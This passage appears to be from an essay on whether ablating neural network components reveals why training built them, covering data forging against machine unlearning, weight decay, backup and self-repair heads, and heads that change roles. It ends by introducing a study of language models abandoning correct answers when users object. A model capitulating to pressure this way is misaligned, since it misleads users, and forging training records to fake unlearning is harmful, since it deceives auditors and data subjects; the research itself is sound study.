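This is the same arrangement as the pair of heads behind induction, but training never changed these heads. Ablating the second one would presumably ruin the model's performance, but training did not build it for anything. Training shaped the embeddings to use heads that were already there, much as some snails keep their eggs in a hollow that the shell's growth leaves anyway. Having plenty of random material to choose from helps, and with a width of 16 the accuracy was only 7.5%.

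### How often real runs coincide

Privacy law gives some people the right to withdraw their data, and the debate over how to honour that right has produced evidence about whether large networks can end in the same weights after different training. According to some proposals, a model has "unlearned" a person's data if training without the data could have produced its weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, object that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same weights, to within the precision of the computer. In what they call forging, a company could take the record of a training run and replace each batch that contains the unwanted data with another batch that has nearly the same gradient. Without changing the model, it could then claim to have unlearned the data.

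Forging seems to be harder than this suggests. When people repeat a training step on different hardware, rounding produces tiny differences in the weights. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences and found that the errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a checker would notice them. In theory, infinitely many batches may share a gradient exactly, but it is hard to find one made up of valid examples, such as images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 255.

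Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. They consider all the data points whose gradient lies within a distance ε of some target, and show that under fairly mild assumptions the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

ε^((n − r)/2)

where n is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If n − r is 10, making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the volume by a factor of 10 billion. The small network above fits this pattern. The inputs that would have produced the same series of updates lie on the line p + q = 1, which has no area.

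Exact coincidences between realistic training runs are therefore probably very rare. Thudi and colleagues' theoretical results on forging also concern datasets from the same source. Two such datasets will mostly contain the same regularities, so training on either would probably build a given component for the same effect. This research supports the second premise better than it supports the third.

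The conclusion still holds, because a single pair of training runs with different histories and identical final weights is enough to show that ablation does not always reveal selection. In practice, even when the weights differ slightly, researchers cannot tell the histories apart if the ablation results differ by less than the measurement noise. But if exact matches are rare, different histories usually leave some difference in the weights, which might be evidence of which history occurred.

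### Evidence that falls short of proof

An observation can be good evidence for a hypothesis without settling it. The usual way to measure its strength is to ask how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if a rival is true:

likelihood ratio = P(this ablation effect, if training built the component for that effect) / P(this ablation effect, if the effect is a by-product)

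To update our odds on the hypothesis, we multiply our prior odds by this ratio. For runs A and B the ratio is exactly 1, because both histories lead to the same result, so the ablation should not change the odds. In other cases the ratio could be much higher.

Suppose researchers had complete training records for 100 attention heads, and training had built 40 of them for copying. Ablation noticeably harms the prediction of repeated text for 36 of those 40 and for 12 of the other 60. The harm is therefore 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely for a head built for copying as for one that was not. A researcher who ablates a new head of the same sort and sees this harm should raise the odds that it was built for copying from 40:60 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If 36 of the other 60 had also shown the harm, the ratio would be only 1.5 and the probability 50%.

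These numbers are invented, and ablation alone could not supply the real ones. The ratio's numerator depends on how often redundancy or self-repair masks the loss of a useful component. The denominator depends on how often by-products turn out to be useful, which researchers can learn only from components whose history they know. The prior odds depend largely on the training data. Someone who knew that p had been a thousand times as common as q would be right to bet that the unit had formed because of p.

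How the researcher chose the component also matters. If each by-product has a 0.1% chance of showing a striking effect, someone who tests 1,000 by-products has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does.

Untrained networks show roughly what to expect when training has had no influence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares trained and random networks on automated scores of how interpretable their features are. If random networks score as well as trained ones, a high score is little evidence that training built the feature. The result may not apply everywhere, since earlier researchers found a difference in one-layer language models, and others found much clearer features in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. A trained network may also have more useful by-products than a random one, because its parts have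 adapted to one another.

Finished models do contain traces of their past. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts in turn, each about different people under invented names. Afterwards, a simple classifier using the model's activations could tell whether a name came from the first set or the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for names the classifier had not seen. They then trained the model for another 30 passes through all six sets mixed together. Although this training did not reward preserving the distinction, the accuracy fell only to about 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

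In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) rely on the fact that models tend to remember recent training examples better than older ones. For more than 40 models modified by further training, they compared the probability each model gave to its original training examples with the order in which those examples had appeared. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should show no correlation beyond chance. For all but six of the modified models, a correlation as strong as the one they found would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million times. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of language models for this kind of research, had found that training order made little difference to memorisation. But it counted passages that a model could recite word for word, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues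 added up tiny differences in probability over many examples.

Both methods need part of the training record, either to train the classifier or to supply the order of the examples. They reveal when some information appeared in training, or which training run produced the model, but not why a particular component formed. The small network also has a trace of its training, since its weight is 0.875 rather than 1, which suggests that training stopped early. But the weight does not show whether p or q was the input.

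### Whether training has to maintain a useful part

A defender of ablation can reply that many training methods include weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight. On this argument, a part that remains at the end of training must have reduced the loss enough to offset the decay. If so, finding that a part is useful would tell us something about why it is there.

In its simplest form, known as L2 decay, the program minimises the ordinary loss on the training data plus a penalty of (d/2) × (the sum of the squared weights), where d sets the strength of the decay. The gradient of the penalty is d × w. Training settles at a stationary point, where the two gradients cancel:

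data gradient = −d × w

Now take a block of weights, such as those of one attention head, and shrink all of them by a small fraction s. The change in the loss on the data is approximately the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

(−d × w) · (−s × w) = s × d × |w|²

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights in the block. This is positive unless every weight in the block is zero. With a decay of 0.01 and a |w|² of 4, shrinking the block by 1% raises the loss by about 0.0004. So if training has really settled, every block that is not zero is helping to keep the loss down. A useless weight would have disappeared. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, it would lose 0.01% of its size at each step and halve about every 6,900 steps.

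This is a good argument, and it resembles the biologist's inference from conserved DNA. For anyone who agrees with Godfrey-Smith that function depends only on recent selection, it may provide most of what they need to establish a function.

However, the argument does not show why a part first formed. If we add decay with d = 0.25 to run A, the weight settles at 0.8, where the data gradient of −0.2 balances the decay term, 0.25 × 0.8. Suppose we then train the network on q alone. The data gradient stays the same, so the weight does not move. q now maintains a weight that formed because of p, although the finished network has not changed.

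Nor do the weights show which examples are doing the maintaining. For networks with one hidden layer, a proof in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) includes a formula for the incoming weights of a hidden unit at a stationary point:

w = a/(d × n) × Σ (target − prediction) × input

Here a is the unit's outgoing weight, n is the number of training examples, and the sum covers the examples that activate the unit. The weights are a sum of contributions from these examples, and examples with larger errors contribute more. A researcher with the training data could work out each contribution, but without the data they have only the total, which many different sets of examples could produce. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes "representer point" methods, which use a similar formula to trace a model's predictions back to training examples.

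Attention heads multiply two matrices, W_O and W_V, and weight decay acts on each of them. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows that at a stationary point of such a product, each matrix equals the other multiplied by the data gradient and divided by the decay strength, apart from signs and transposes. Each matrix therefore stays nonzero only because the other does.

An ordinary ablation does not test this directly. The equation describes how slightly shrinking a block affects the training loss on the training data, while researchers usually ablate components on other text and often use another score. Slight shrinking may also raise the loss even if removing the block entirely would lower it, because the loss can rise at first and then fall.

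### Where the maintenance argument fails

Without decay, a useful part needs no maintenance. If run A continues for long enough, w approaches 1 and both the error and the gradient disappear. There is then no training pressure on the unit, but ablating it would still raise the loss from 0 to 0.5. A useless weight would also have a gradient of zero and would stay where it was. In this case, ablation can tell a useful part from a useless one, but a part's persistence is no evidence that it was useful.

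Developers also tend to stop training large language models before the weights have settled, so the data gradient and weight decay may not balance. A part that stopped being useful late in training may not have had time to shrink. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which also slows the decay.

Some weights never reach such a balance. Many networks normalise the output of a layer, rescaling it to a standard size. Doubling the weights before this step changes nothing, because the normalisation undoes it. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) and *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) both explain that the gradient for such weights is always at right angles to the weights, so it cannot cancel the decay, which points towards zero. Each gradient step makes the weight vector slightly longer, as the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle is longer than its other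 sides, and decay shortens it again. If the vector has a length of 1 and the step a length of 0.1, the new length is about 1.005, and a decay of about 0.5% restores it. Shrinking these weights a little has no effect on the loss, even if removing them would increase it greatly.

The optimizer matters too. AdamW, a common choice for language models, shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) proved that if AdamW computes gradients on all the data at once and converges, then under its usual settings it reaches a point that meets the standard conditions for minimising the loss on the data while keeping every weight between −1/d and 1/d, where d is the weight decay. Any weight strictly between these limits therefore has a data gradient of zero. With a decay of 0.1 the limits are −10 and 10, and few weights in a language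 model would be near them. Most weights would then meet the same zero-gradient condition at the end point as they would without decay. Real training uses small batches and may stop well short of this point.

Small batches can themselves keep weights in place. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained a network with two layers to reproduce its input. Each layer adds something to what it receives, so the network can do this perfectly if all its weights are zero. It can also do it if the second layer undoes whatever the first layer does, and the average loss is the same either way. The researchers added random noise to the targets. When some parts of the target were noisier than others, training settled on weights that were not zero, even with decay. For each part of the input, the first layer multiplied the signal by approximately

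(variance of the noise)^(1/4)

and the second layer divided it by the same amount. Weight decay pulled these factors towards 1, but they did not reach it. The reason is that the gradient varies from batch to batch, and training drifts towards weights for which these variations are smaller.

Ablation would be misleading here. If the variance is 1/16, the first layer halves the signal and the second doubles it. Removing only the first layer's contribution makes the output twice as large as it should be, so the layer looks essential. But removing both contributions leaves a network that works perfectly. Improving the average prediction is not the reason the weights are there. Arditi and colleagues' theory covers only simple linear networks, and they do not know how far it extends to other networks.

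### Saphra on "interpretability creationism"

Naomi Saphra uses the term "interpretability creationism" for methods that examine a finished model and ignore how it developed. In her 2023 article of that name in The Gradient, she recalls that Europeans once believed a bird felt honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in her nest and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. Once people knew how cuckoos had evolved, they could see that the bird was being tricked. Saphra thinks researchers tell similar stories about neural networks whenever they find a part whose behaviour makes sense to them.

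She does not think experiments on the finished model are enough to correct this. An ablation can give later layers activations unlike any they received in training, and the network may then behave erratically even if the removed part was unimportant. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, she describes a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron might be responsible for French, or it might just interact strongly with many other parts.

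Biology suggests other explanations for the parts that researchers find. Some may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Others may be side effects of training, the way much of our DNA may be a side effect of evolution. A part may also have been necessary for something that came later, as light sensitivity had to evolve before complex eyes. Saphra considers vestiges plausible because models change so much during training. Language models mostly predict from short runs of words at first and learn more complex patterns later.

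She describes a mistake she nearly made. Her colleagues had trained many text classifiers that differed only in their random starting conditions, and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, some of which generalised better than others. This suggested that training could get trapped in one cluster or another. But the worse cluster might have contained only slower learners that would eventually have joined the better one, and the researchers could not tell which was true from the finished models alone. When they examined versions saved during training, they found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, though some others moved to a better one.

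Saphra's proposal is modest. Researchers who analyse a finished model should repeat the analysis on several earlier versions. She accepts that claims about causes need experiments, and that some claims need no history at all, since even ancient people could see that "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". (The last of these is a joke at the expense of an old theory that the brain cools the blood.)

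Her later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, works through an example. Some attention heads in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, attend to words with a particular grammatical relation to the current one, such as the object of a verb. In 2019 one group of researchers found that these heads reveal much of a sentence's grammatical structure. Another group found that removing such heads damaged the model more than removing others. Together these findings seemed to show that the model relies on these heads to handle grammar.

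Saphra gives two reasons why the second finding could mislead. The heads may have been useful early in training, before the model developed something better. By then, other parts may have adapted to the heads' output, so removing the heads does harm even though the model no longer uses them for grammar. Ablation can also make a part seem unimportant even though the model could not have learned its final method without it. Saphra compares such a part to webbing that lets an animal glide before its descendants have wings.

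If removing a vestigial head that other parts have adapted to does about as much damage as removing a head the model needs for grammar, then the likelihood ratio is close to one and the damage is no evidence for either account. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), a study Saphra worked on, calls the earlier results weak evidence for this sort of reason. Comparing models did not help much either. Among 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting conditions, those whose attention followed grammar more closely were not significantly better at grammar.

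One reply to Saphra is that the present mechanism may be all we need for prediction and control. Two models with the same weights respond the same way to every input, whatever their histories. If we keep training them on the same data with the same optimizer in the same state, they will also change the same way. Someone who wants to stop a model from producing a certain output can look for the components that produce it now without knowing how they arose.

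This reply is right for anyone who fully understands the weights, but nobody understands a large model that well. Until someone does, knowing the model's training history may help us judge which of several accounts of a component is more likely to hold on untested inputs. The reply is also less convincing when the aim is to train another model. If a developer removes all examples with p = 1 from the training data, the unit will not form under run A's recipe but will form as before under run B's. Studying the present mechanism of either network would not help the developer predict this.

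### Ablating saved versions of a model

Many developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Ablating the same component at each checkpoint can reveal things that ablating only the final model cannot. An effect that is large in the middle of training and close to zero at the end would suggest that the component is a vestige or that other components have taken over its work. If the effect stays the same while the network around the component changes, it is less likely to be an accident of how the final parts fit together. If the model could already do the task before the component appeared, the component cannot explain how the model first learned it. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability.

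The versions of BERT that Chen and colleagues trained show how informative the order of changes during training can be. They scored how closely each checkpoint's attention matched the grammatical structure of sentences, and tested whether the model rated grammatical sentences above similar ungrammatical ones. They dated each change to the step at which the rate of improvement increased most sharply. In three runs with different starting conditions, the attention score rose abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, as the overall loss fell steeply. The model's accuracy on difficult sentences began to improve rapidly just afterwards.

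The comparison across the 25 finished models showed no clear connection between the two. The checkpoints suggest one but do not prove it, because both changes might have followed from a third that nobody measured, with the grammatical heads appearing first. Ablating the heads at step 25,000 would show what they contributed to the model's predictions at that step, but not whether the model needed them to learn what it could do at step 50,000. Testing that requires changing the training itself, as Chen and colleagues went on to do.

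Runs A and B show that checkpoints may be of little help in finding what drove the learning. The two networks have the same weights at every step, so a researcher who saved both after every update and ablated each copy would get the same series for both: 0, 0.375, 0.469 and 0.492. To find which input had caused the weight to grow, the researcher would need the training examples or a new run without some of them.

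In principle, this information is easy to collect. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training, whereas scientists in many other fields have to infer how their systems change. In practice, as Saphra told Quanta Magazine, companies rarely release checkpoints, even for models whose weights they share, and outsiders can hardly ever compare more than one training run of a large model.

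## Mechanisms whose present role and training history differ

A component's present effects and its training history can combine in four ways, and the table gives an example of each from a real network. "Trained for the effect" means training built or maintained the component because the effect lowered the loss.

| | Trained for the effect | Not trained for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Has the effect now | Induction heads copy repeated text. (History likely, but inferred from the improvement in predictions as the heads form.) | In a transformer whose inner layers stayed at random weights, two heads find the value that followed a marker. (History known: training never changed these heads.) |
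| Lacks the effect now | A network that learned modular addition first stored the answers to its training examples and later lost them. (History observed during training.) | A direction in the model Qwen2.5-1.5B partly predicts whether the model will give in to a user who objects, but removing it has no clear effect. (History conjectured.) |

Ablation helps to show whether a mechanism has a causal role now, but not whether training selected it for that role. Self-repair is the hardest case to classify. When a researcher ablates one component, later components make up for part of the loss. This effect is real, so self-repair has a present causal role, but researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether training produced any mechanism specifically for it.

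### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered the circuit in GPT-2 Small that Miller and colleagues later tested. Its 26 attention heads complete a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Near the end of the circuit, three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. In the ablated model, they found other heads promoting the right name, and they called the eight with the most direct influence backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these had behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses.

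Ablating one head at a time does little to identify these backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well different rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads pick out the eight backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model scores 0.60, while ranking them by how much that effect grows once the name movers are ablated scores 0.94.

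Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero so that a network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. If dropout sometimes disrupted the name movers, a head that could supply the name anyway would have lowered the loss, and gradient descent would have strengthened it. Backup would then be a selected effect of these heads.

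They also thought it unlikely that gradient descent would favour two perfectly redundant parts. Parts that look redundant on one task may have different functions elsewhere, as the genes MyoD and Myf-5 do in mice.

### Compensation without dropout

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 promote the model's answer more strongly.

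The late MLP layers also changed. In the intact model they often lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer, and they lowered it less after the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in that logit.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it. They say this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout may still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which is a different model. Training GPT-2 Small again without dropout could test this.

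If dropout is not the cause, it is unclear how a network benefits from being able to survive the loss of a layer, since this never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues offer a conjecture based on the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four kinds of question about why animals behave as they do. Gradient descent might occasionally break a component, and a network that could compensate would do better during training. Training would then have favoured compensation, even though it is useless in the finished model.

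The "natural dropout" conjecture has some support from Lan and colleagues' finding that many weights move in an unhelpful direction at any given training step. But those movements are tiny, and natural dropout would require updates that disable a large part of a layer. McGrath and colleagues present no evidence that such updates occur.

### Rescaling and anti-erasure

Part of self-repair has a much duller explanation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They distinguish between the change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

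self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the network overcompensated, so ablating a useful head improved its prediction.

The dull explanation is LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model converts it into logits. LayerNorm divides the stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. A head that promotes the right token often points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it makes the stream shorter. Dividing by the new, smaller number S′ then enlarges whatever is left:

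change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, although every other component has the same output as before.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. For heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M, rescaling accounts for all self-repair, because no other component comes after them. This part of self-repair is a by-product, because dividing by S involves no weights that training could adjust, and people include LayerNorm in networks to make training more stable.

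Anti-erasure is a second mechanism. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the neuron seems to have repaired 0.7 of the damage.

When a head is ablated, a few neurons often do much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But these neurons vary with the text. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens, so the model does not seem to have a fixed set of repair neurons.

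### Why self-repair might exist

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves deliberately, but they came to suspect that many cases of self-repair are side effects of putting a network into a state that no input would produce. They also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, on which each layer starts from a rough guess at the next token and reduces the remaining error. For example, several heads might be able to supply a missing name. Once one head has supplied it, later heads have less error to reduce. If a researcher ablates the earlier head, the name is still missing and a later head supplies it.

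Some evidence supports this. Backup name movers move names in more general text, even without any ablation. They also start doing so on the original task if researchers give them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. Some heads contribute less when researchers add the heads' own output to their input, as if the work were already done.

The evidence against it is also considerable. Self-repair does not seem to occur when induction heads or the heads that attend to the previous token are ablated. Some circuits also depend on several heads acting in a fixed order, so a later head could not easily replace an earlier one.

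If the hypothesis is right, training shaped the backup heads to supply names, which they sometimes do without any ablation. Their ability to supply a name after an ablation would come from that same function.

### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued that it has one. They claim that the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation only changes the signal they respond to.

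To test this, they needed to weaken a component gradually. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise worded alike, and asked for a verdict on each. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They set the core's activation to

activation = m − (λ/2) × Δ

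where m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value. At λ = 0 it does not distinguish between the statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the other statement.

All the usual kinds of ablation correspond to doses on this scale. The toy component from earlier outputs 5 on some inputs and 3 on others. On an input where it outputs 5, m is 4 and Δ is −2, so the activation is 4 + λ. Mean ablation sets the activation to 4, which is a dose of 0. Resample ablation sets it to 5 or 3, which is a dose of 1 or −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −4, far outside the normal range. In a real model, m and Δ vary from one pair to another, so the same ablation gives different pairs different doses.

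Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of many later directions contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They did this by replacing the direction's activation with its value on the other statement and recording how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. A negative contribution means that the direction works against the right verdict. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, most directions came close to a straight line, which Ahmad and colleagues call an affine law:

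contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the direction contributes more to the right verdict as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the direction passes on the core's signal, and they call it a relay.

One counterweight is a neuron in Llama-3-8B that suppresses words such as "lie" and "lying". For true statements, its contribution is about −0.011 − 0.032λ, where λ is the dose. In the intact model (λ = 1) this is −0.043, so the neuron works slightly against the right verdict. The contribution is −0.011 at a dose of 0 and +0.021 at −1. The measurements between doses of 1 and −1 suggest that the neuron responds steadily to the core, although a comparison of the two endpoints alone might lead someone to conclude that it had started supporting the right verdict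 to repair the damage.

Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Among those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold for other directions, because the researchers chose ones that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

The line explained between 65% and 91% of the variation across the four models at doses of ½ and −½, which were not used to fit it. A curve fitted better, so the results support a smooth, roughly linear response rather than an exact linear law. They are hard to reconcile with a backup that stays off until the core fails. At doses beyond −1, the response levelled off and the line no longer fitted.

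### The backup heads again

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads in the circuit come late enough for the core to affect them, and seven of these followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five of them were backup name movers.

The other three heads fit less well. Two are backup name movers with slopes indistinguishable from zero. The third, which normally makes the right name less likely, had a curved response. That response became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled another head, which seemed to pass on much of the core's influence.

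Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the steepest among the backup name movers. Earlier researchers had found that 10.7 suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Much of the apparent repair in GPT-2 Small may therefore come from 10.7 no longer suppressing "Mary" when the name movers stop promoting it.

A counterweight can still promote the right answer. One of the seven heads is the remaining name mover, and Wang and colleagues found that it promotes the right name in the intact model. Its negative slope means only that it promotes the name less when the other two name movers are active. Ahmad and colleagues describe compensation as an opposition already present in the intact model, but this opposition is to the core's signal, not necessarily to the right answer.

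This weakens the case for backup as a selected function. That case rested partly on the backup heads seeming to act only when the name movers were ablated, which would be a strange coincidence if training had not selected for it. If five of them respond to the name movers all the time, there is less coincidence to explain. Their response to an ablation may be a by-product of a connection that exists for some other reason, or for no reason.

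But a response can be permanent and still have been selected. A thermostat responds to the temperature all day, but people install it to keep a room warm in cold weather. A network trained with dropout might well develop heads that always respond a little to the strength of the name movers, because this compensates when the name movers' output is occasionally lost. Such heads would have negative slopes too, so the slopes Ahmad and colleagues measured in finished models can't show whether the response was selected.

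Their explanation may also be less general than they suggest. They studied one kind of verdict in four models and one circuit in a fifth, and did not test the layers that took over in Chinchilla. In the neurons they checked, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures measure different things, since Rushing and Nanda looked at heads' direct effects on ordinary text.

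### Why training might produce an opposition

Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the logit of the correct name, which other heads promote. They speculated that the two heads help the model hedge. The loss is very high when a model is confident and wrong, so a head that reduces confidence can be useful even when it opposes the correct answer.

Suppose a model gives a name a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative 0.01, but the name is right just 90% of the time. The average loss is −0.9 × ln 0.99 − 0.1 × ln 0.01, or about 0.47 nats. If a later head lowers the name's probability to 0.90, the average loss falls to about 0.33. On test sentences where the name is always right, the same head only raises the loss, so ablating it improves the score. If this hedging explains the head, training produced it because it opposes the name movers, and self-repair is a by-product.

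The opposition might be a by-product of how these heads handle other kinds of text. In GPT-2 Small, a head's slope tended to be steeper when the weights that form its query aligned more closely with the name movers' output, though with only ten heads this pattern is suggestive at best. Once the name movers have written "Mary" into the residual stream, these heads may attend to something else simply because their queries have changed.

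Ahmad and colleagues do provide one piece of evidence about training history. They compared each of their four models, which had been trained to follow instructions, with its base version from before that training. The neurons they checked already responded to the core in the base versions, though two in Llama that clearly worked against the right verdict after instruction training had done so only weakly before it. The connection therefore dates mostly from pretraining, when the models learned to predict ordinary text.

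Finding out why the mechanism formed would require records from pretraining. If hedging is the reason, the opposing weights should have grown mainly because of passages where the model was too confident. If dropout is the reason, the slopes should be much smaller in a model trained the same way but without dropout.

### Heads that change roles

Some attention heads may have had a different role earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied how models learn a task from examples in a prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model should continue with "slow". Some heads produce an output that represents the task, which here is to give the opposite word. Researchers call this output a function vector, because adding it to the model's activations on a different prompt can make the model perform the task there.

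To identify function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the right answer's probability rose. They compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models.

In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy on such tasks about as little as ablating random heads, provided the researchers left the strongest function-vector heads intact. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more. Induction heads generally mattered more than function-vector heads for Olsson and colleagues' score, which compares the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. The two kinds of head therefore have different causal roles, though both roles had been called "in-context learning".

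Yin and Steinhardt looked at eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had started by matching prefixes, some as strongly as the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores later fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

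This looks like co-option, and Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. But the evidence is correlational. It shows that the same heads had one property and later another, not that the first helped to produce the second. Heads in certain layers might be well placed to learn both. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so an early induction stage is not necessary for every head.

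Yin and Steinhardt also consider that these heads may never have changed roles. A head might do both jobs, and its induction score might fall only because it now spreads its attention more widely. They think this is less likely, because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces performance. To test the stepping-stone conjecture, they suggest removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

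Even a successful test of that kind would not fully establish why training produced and kept the head. A head is a case of co-option only if training first built it to match prefixes and later maintained it for something else. High scores at two checkpoints show only what the head did at those times. Researchers would also need to show that repeated text drove the early updates and that tasks with examples drove the later ones.

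In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe what may be another case. Besides ordinary induction heads, which copy one token at a time, they found "concept" induction heads that copy the meaning of a whole word, even when the word consists of several tokens. When they ablated 32 ordinary heads in Llama-2-7B and asked the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads had copied single tokens earlier in training. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, so this change may depend on the model or its training data.

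### Mechanisms that training leaves behind

Sometimes a mechanism loses its role without gaining another. In Neel Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, the memorised answers disappeared after the network developed a general method.

Weight decay helps explain why the stored answers disappeared. Once the general method predicted the same answers, the weights that stored them no longer reduced the loss enough to offset the decay.

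Ablating the finished network would reveal the general method but not the memorised answers that came before it. Ablating a checkpoint from the middle of training might reveal both, since the general method can form while the memorised answers are still there. Someone who found the weights left over from memorisation at that stage could easily mistake them for noise or for a minor part of the general method.

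Useless leftovers should be fairly rare in models trained for a long time with weight decay. At the decay rate in the earlier example, a useless weight would shrink to about a thousandth of its size in 69,000 steps, less than half the length of Pythia's training. Leftovers are more likely to survive if decay is weak, if training stops early, or if other parts of the model have come to depend on them, as Saphra suggests may have happened with BERT's grammatical heads.

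A mechanism can also lose one role and keep another. Pythia's accuracy on few-shot tasks began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads appeared. The induction heads may have caused that early improvement, although they hardly affect accuracy on these tasks in the larger finished models. They still help to predict repeated text, so they are not vestiges. Researchers could test whether they once mattered for few-shot tasks by ablating them at a checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 16,000.

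### Giving in to a user who objects

Language models often change a correct answer when a user tells them it is wrong. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that produces this behaviour. They put 568 trivia questions to eight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. After each answer, the user objected by simply doubting it, citing an expert, expressing distress, or saying that other people disagreed.

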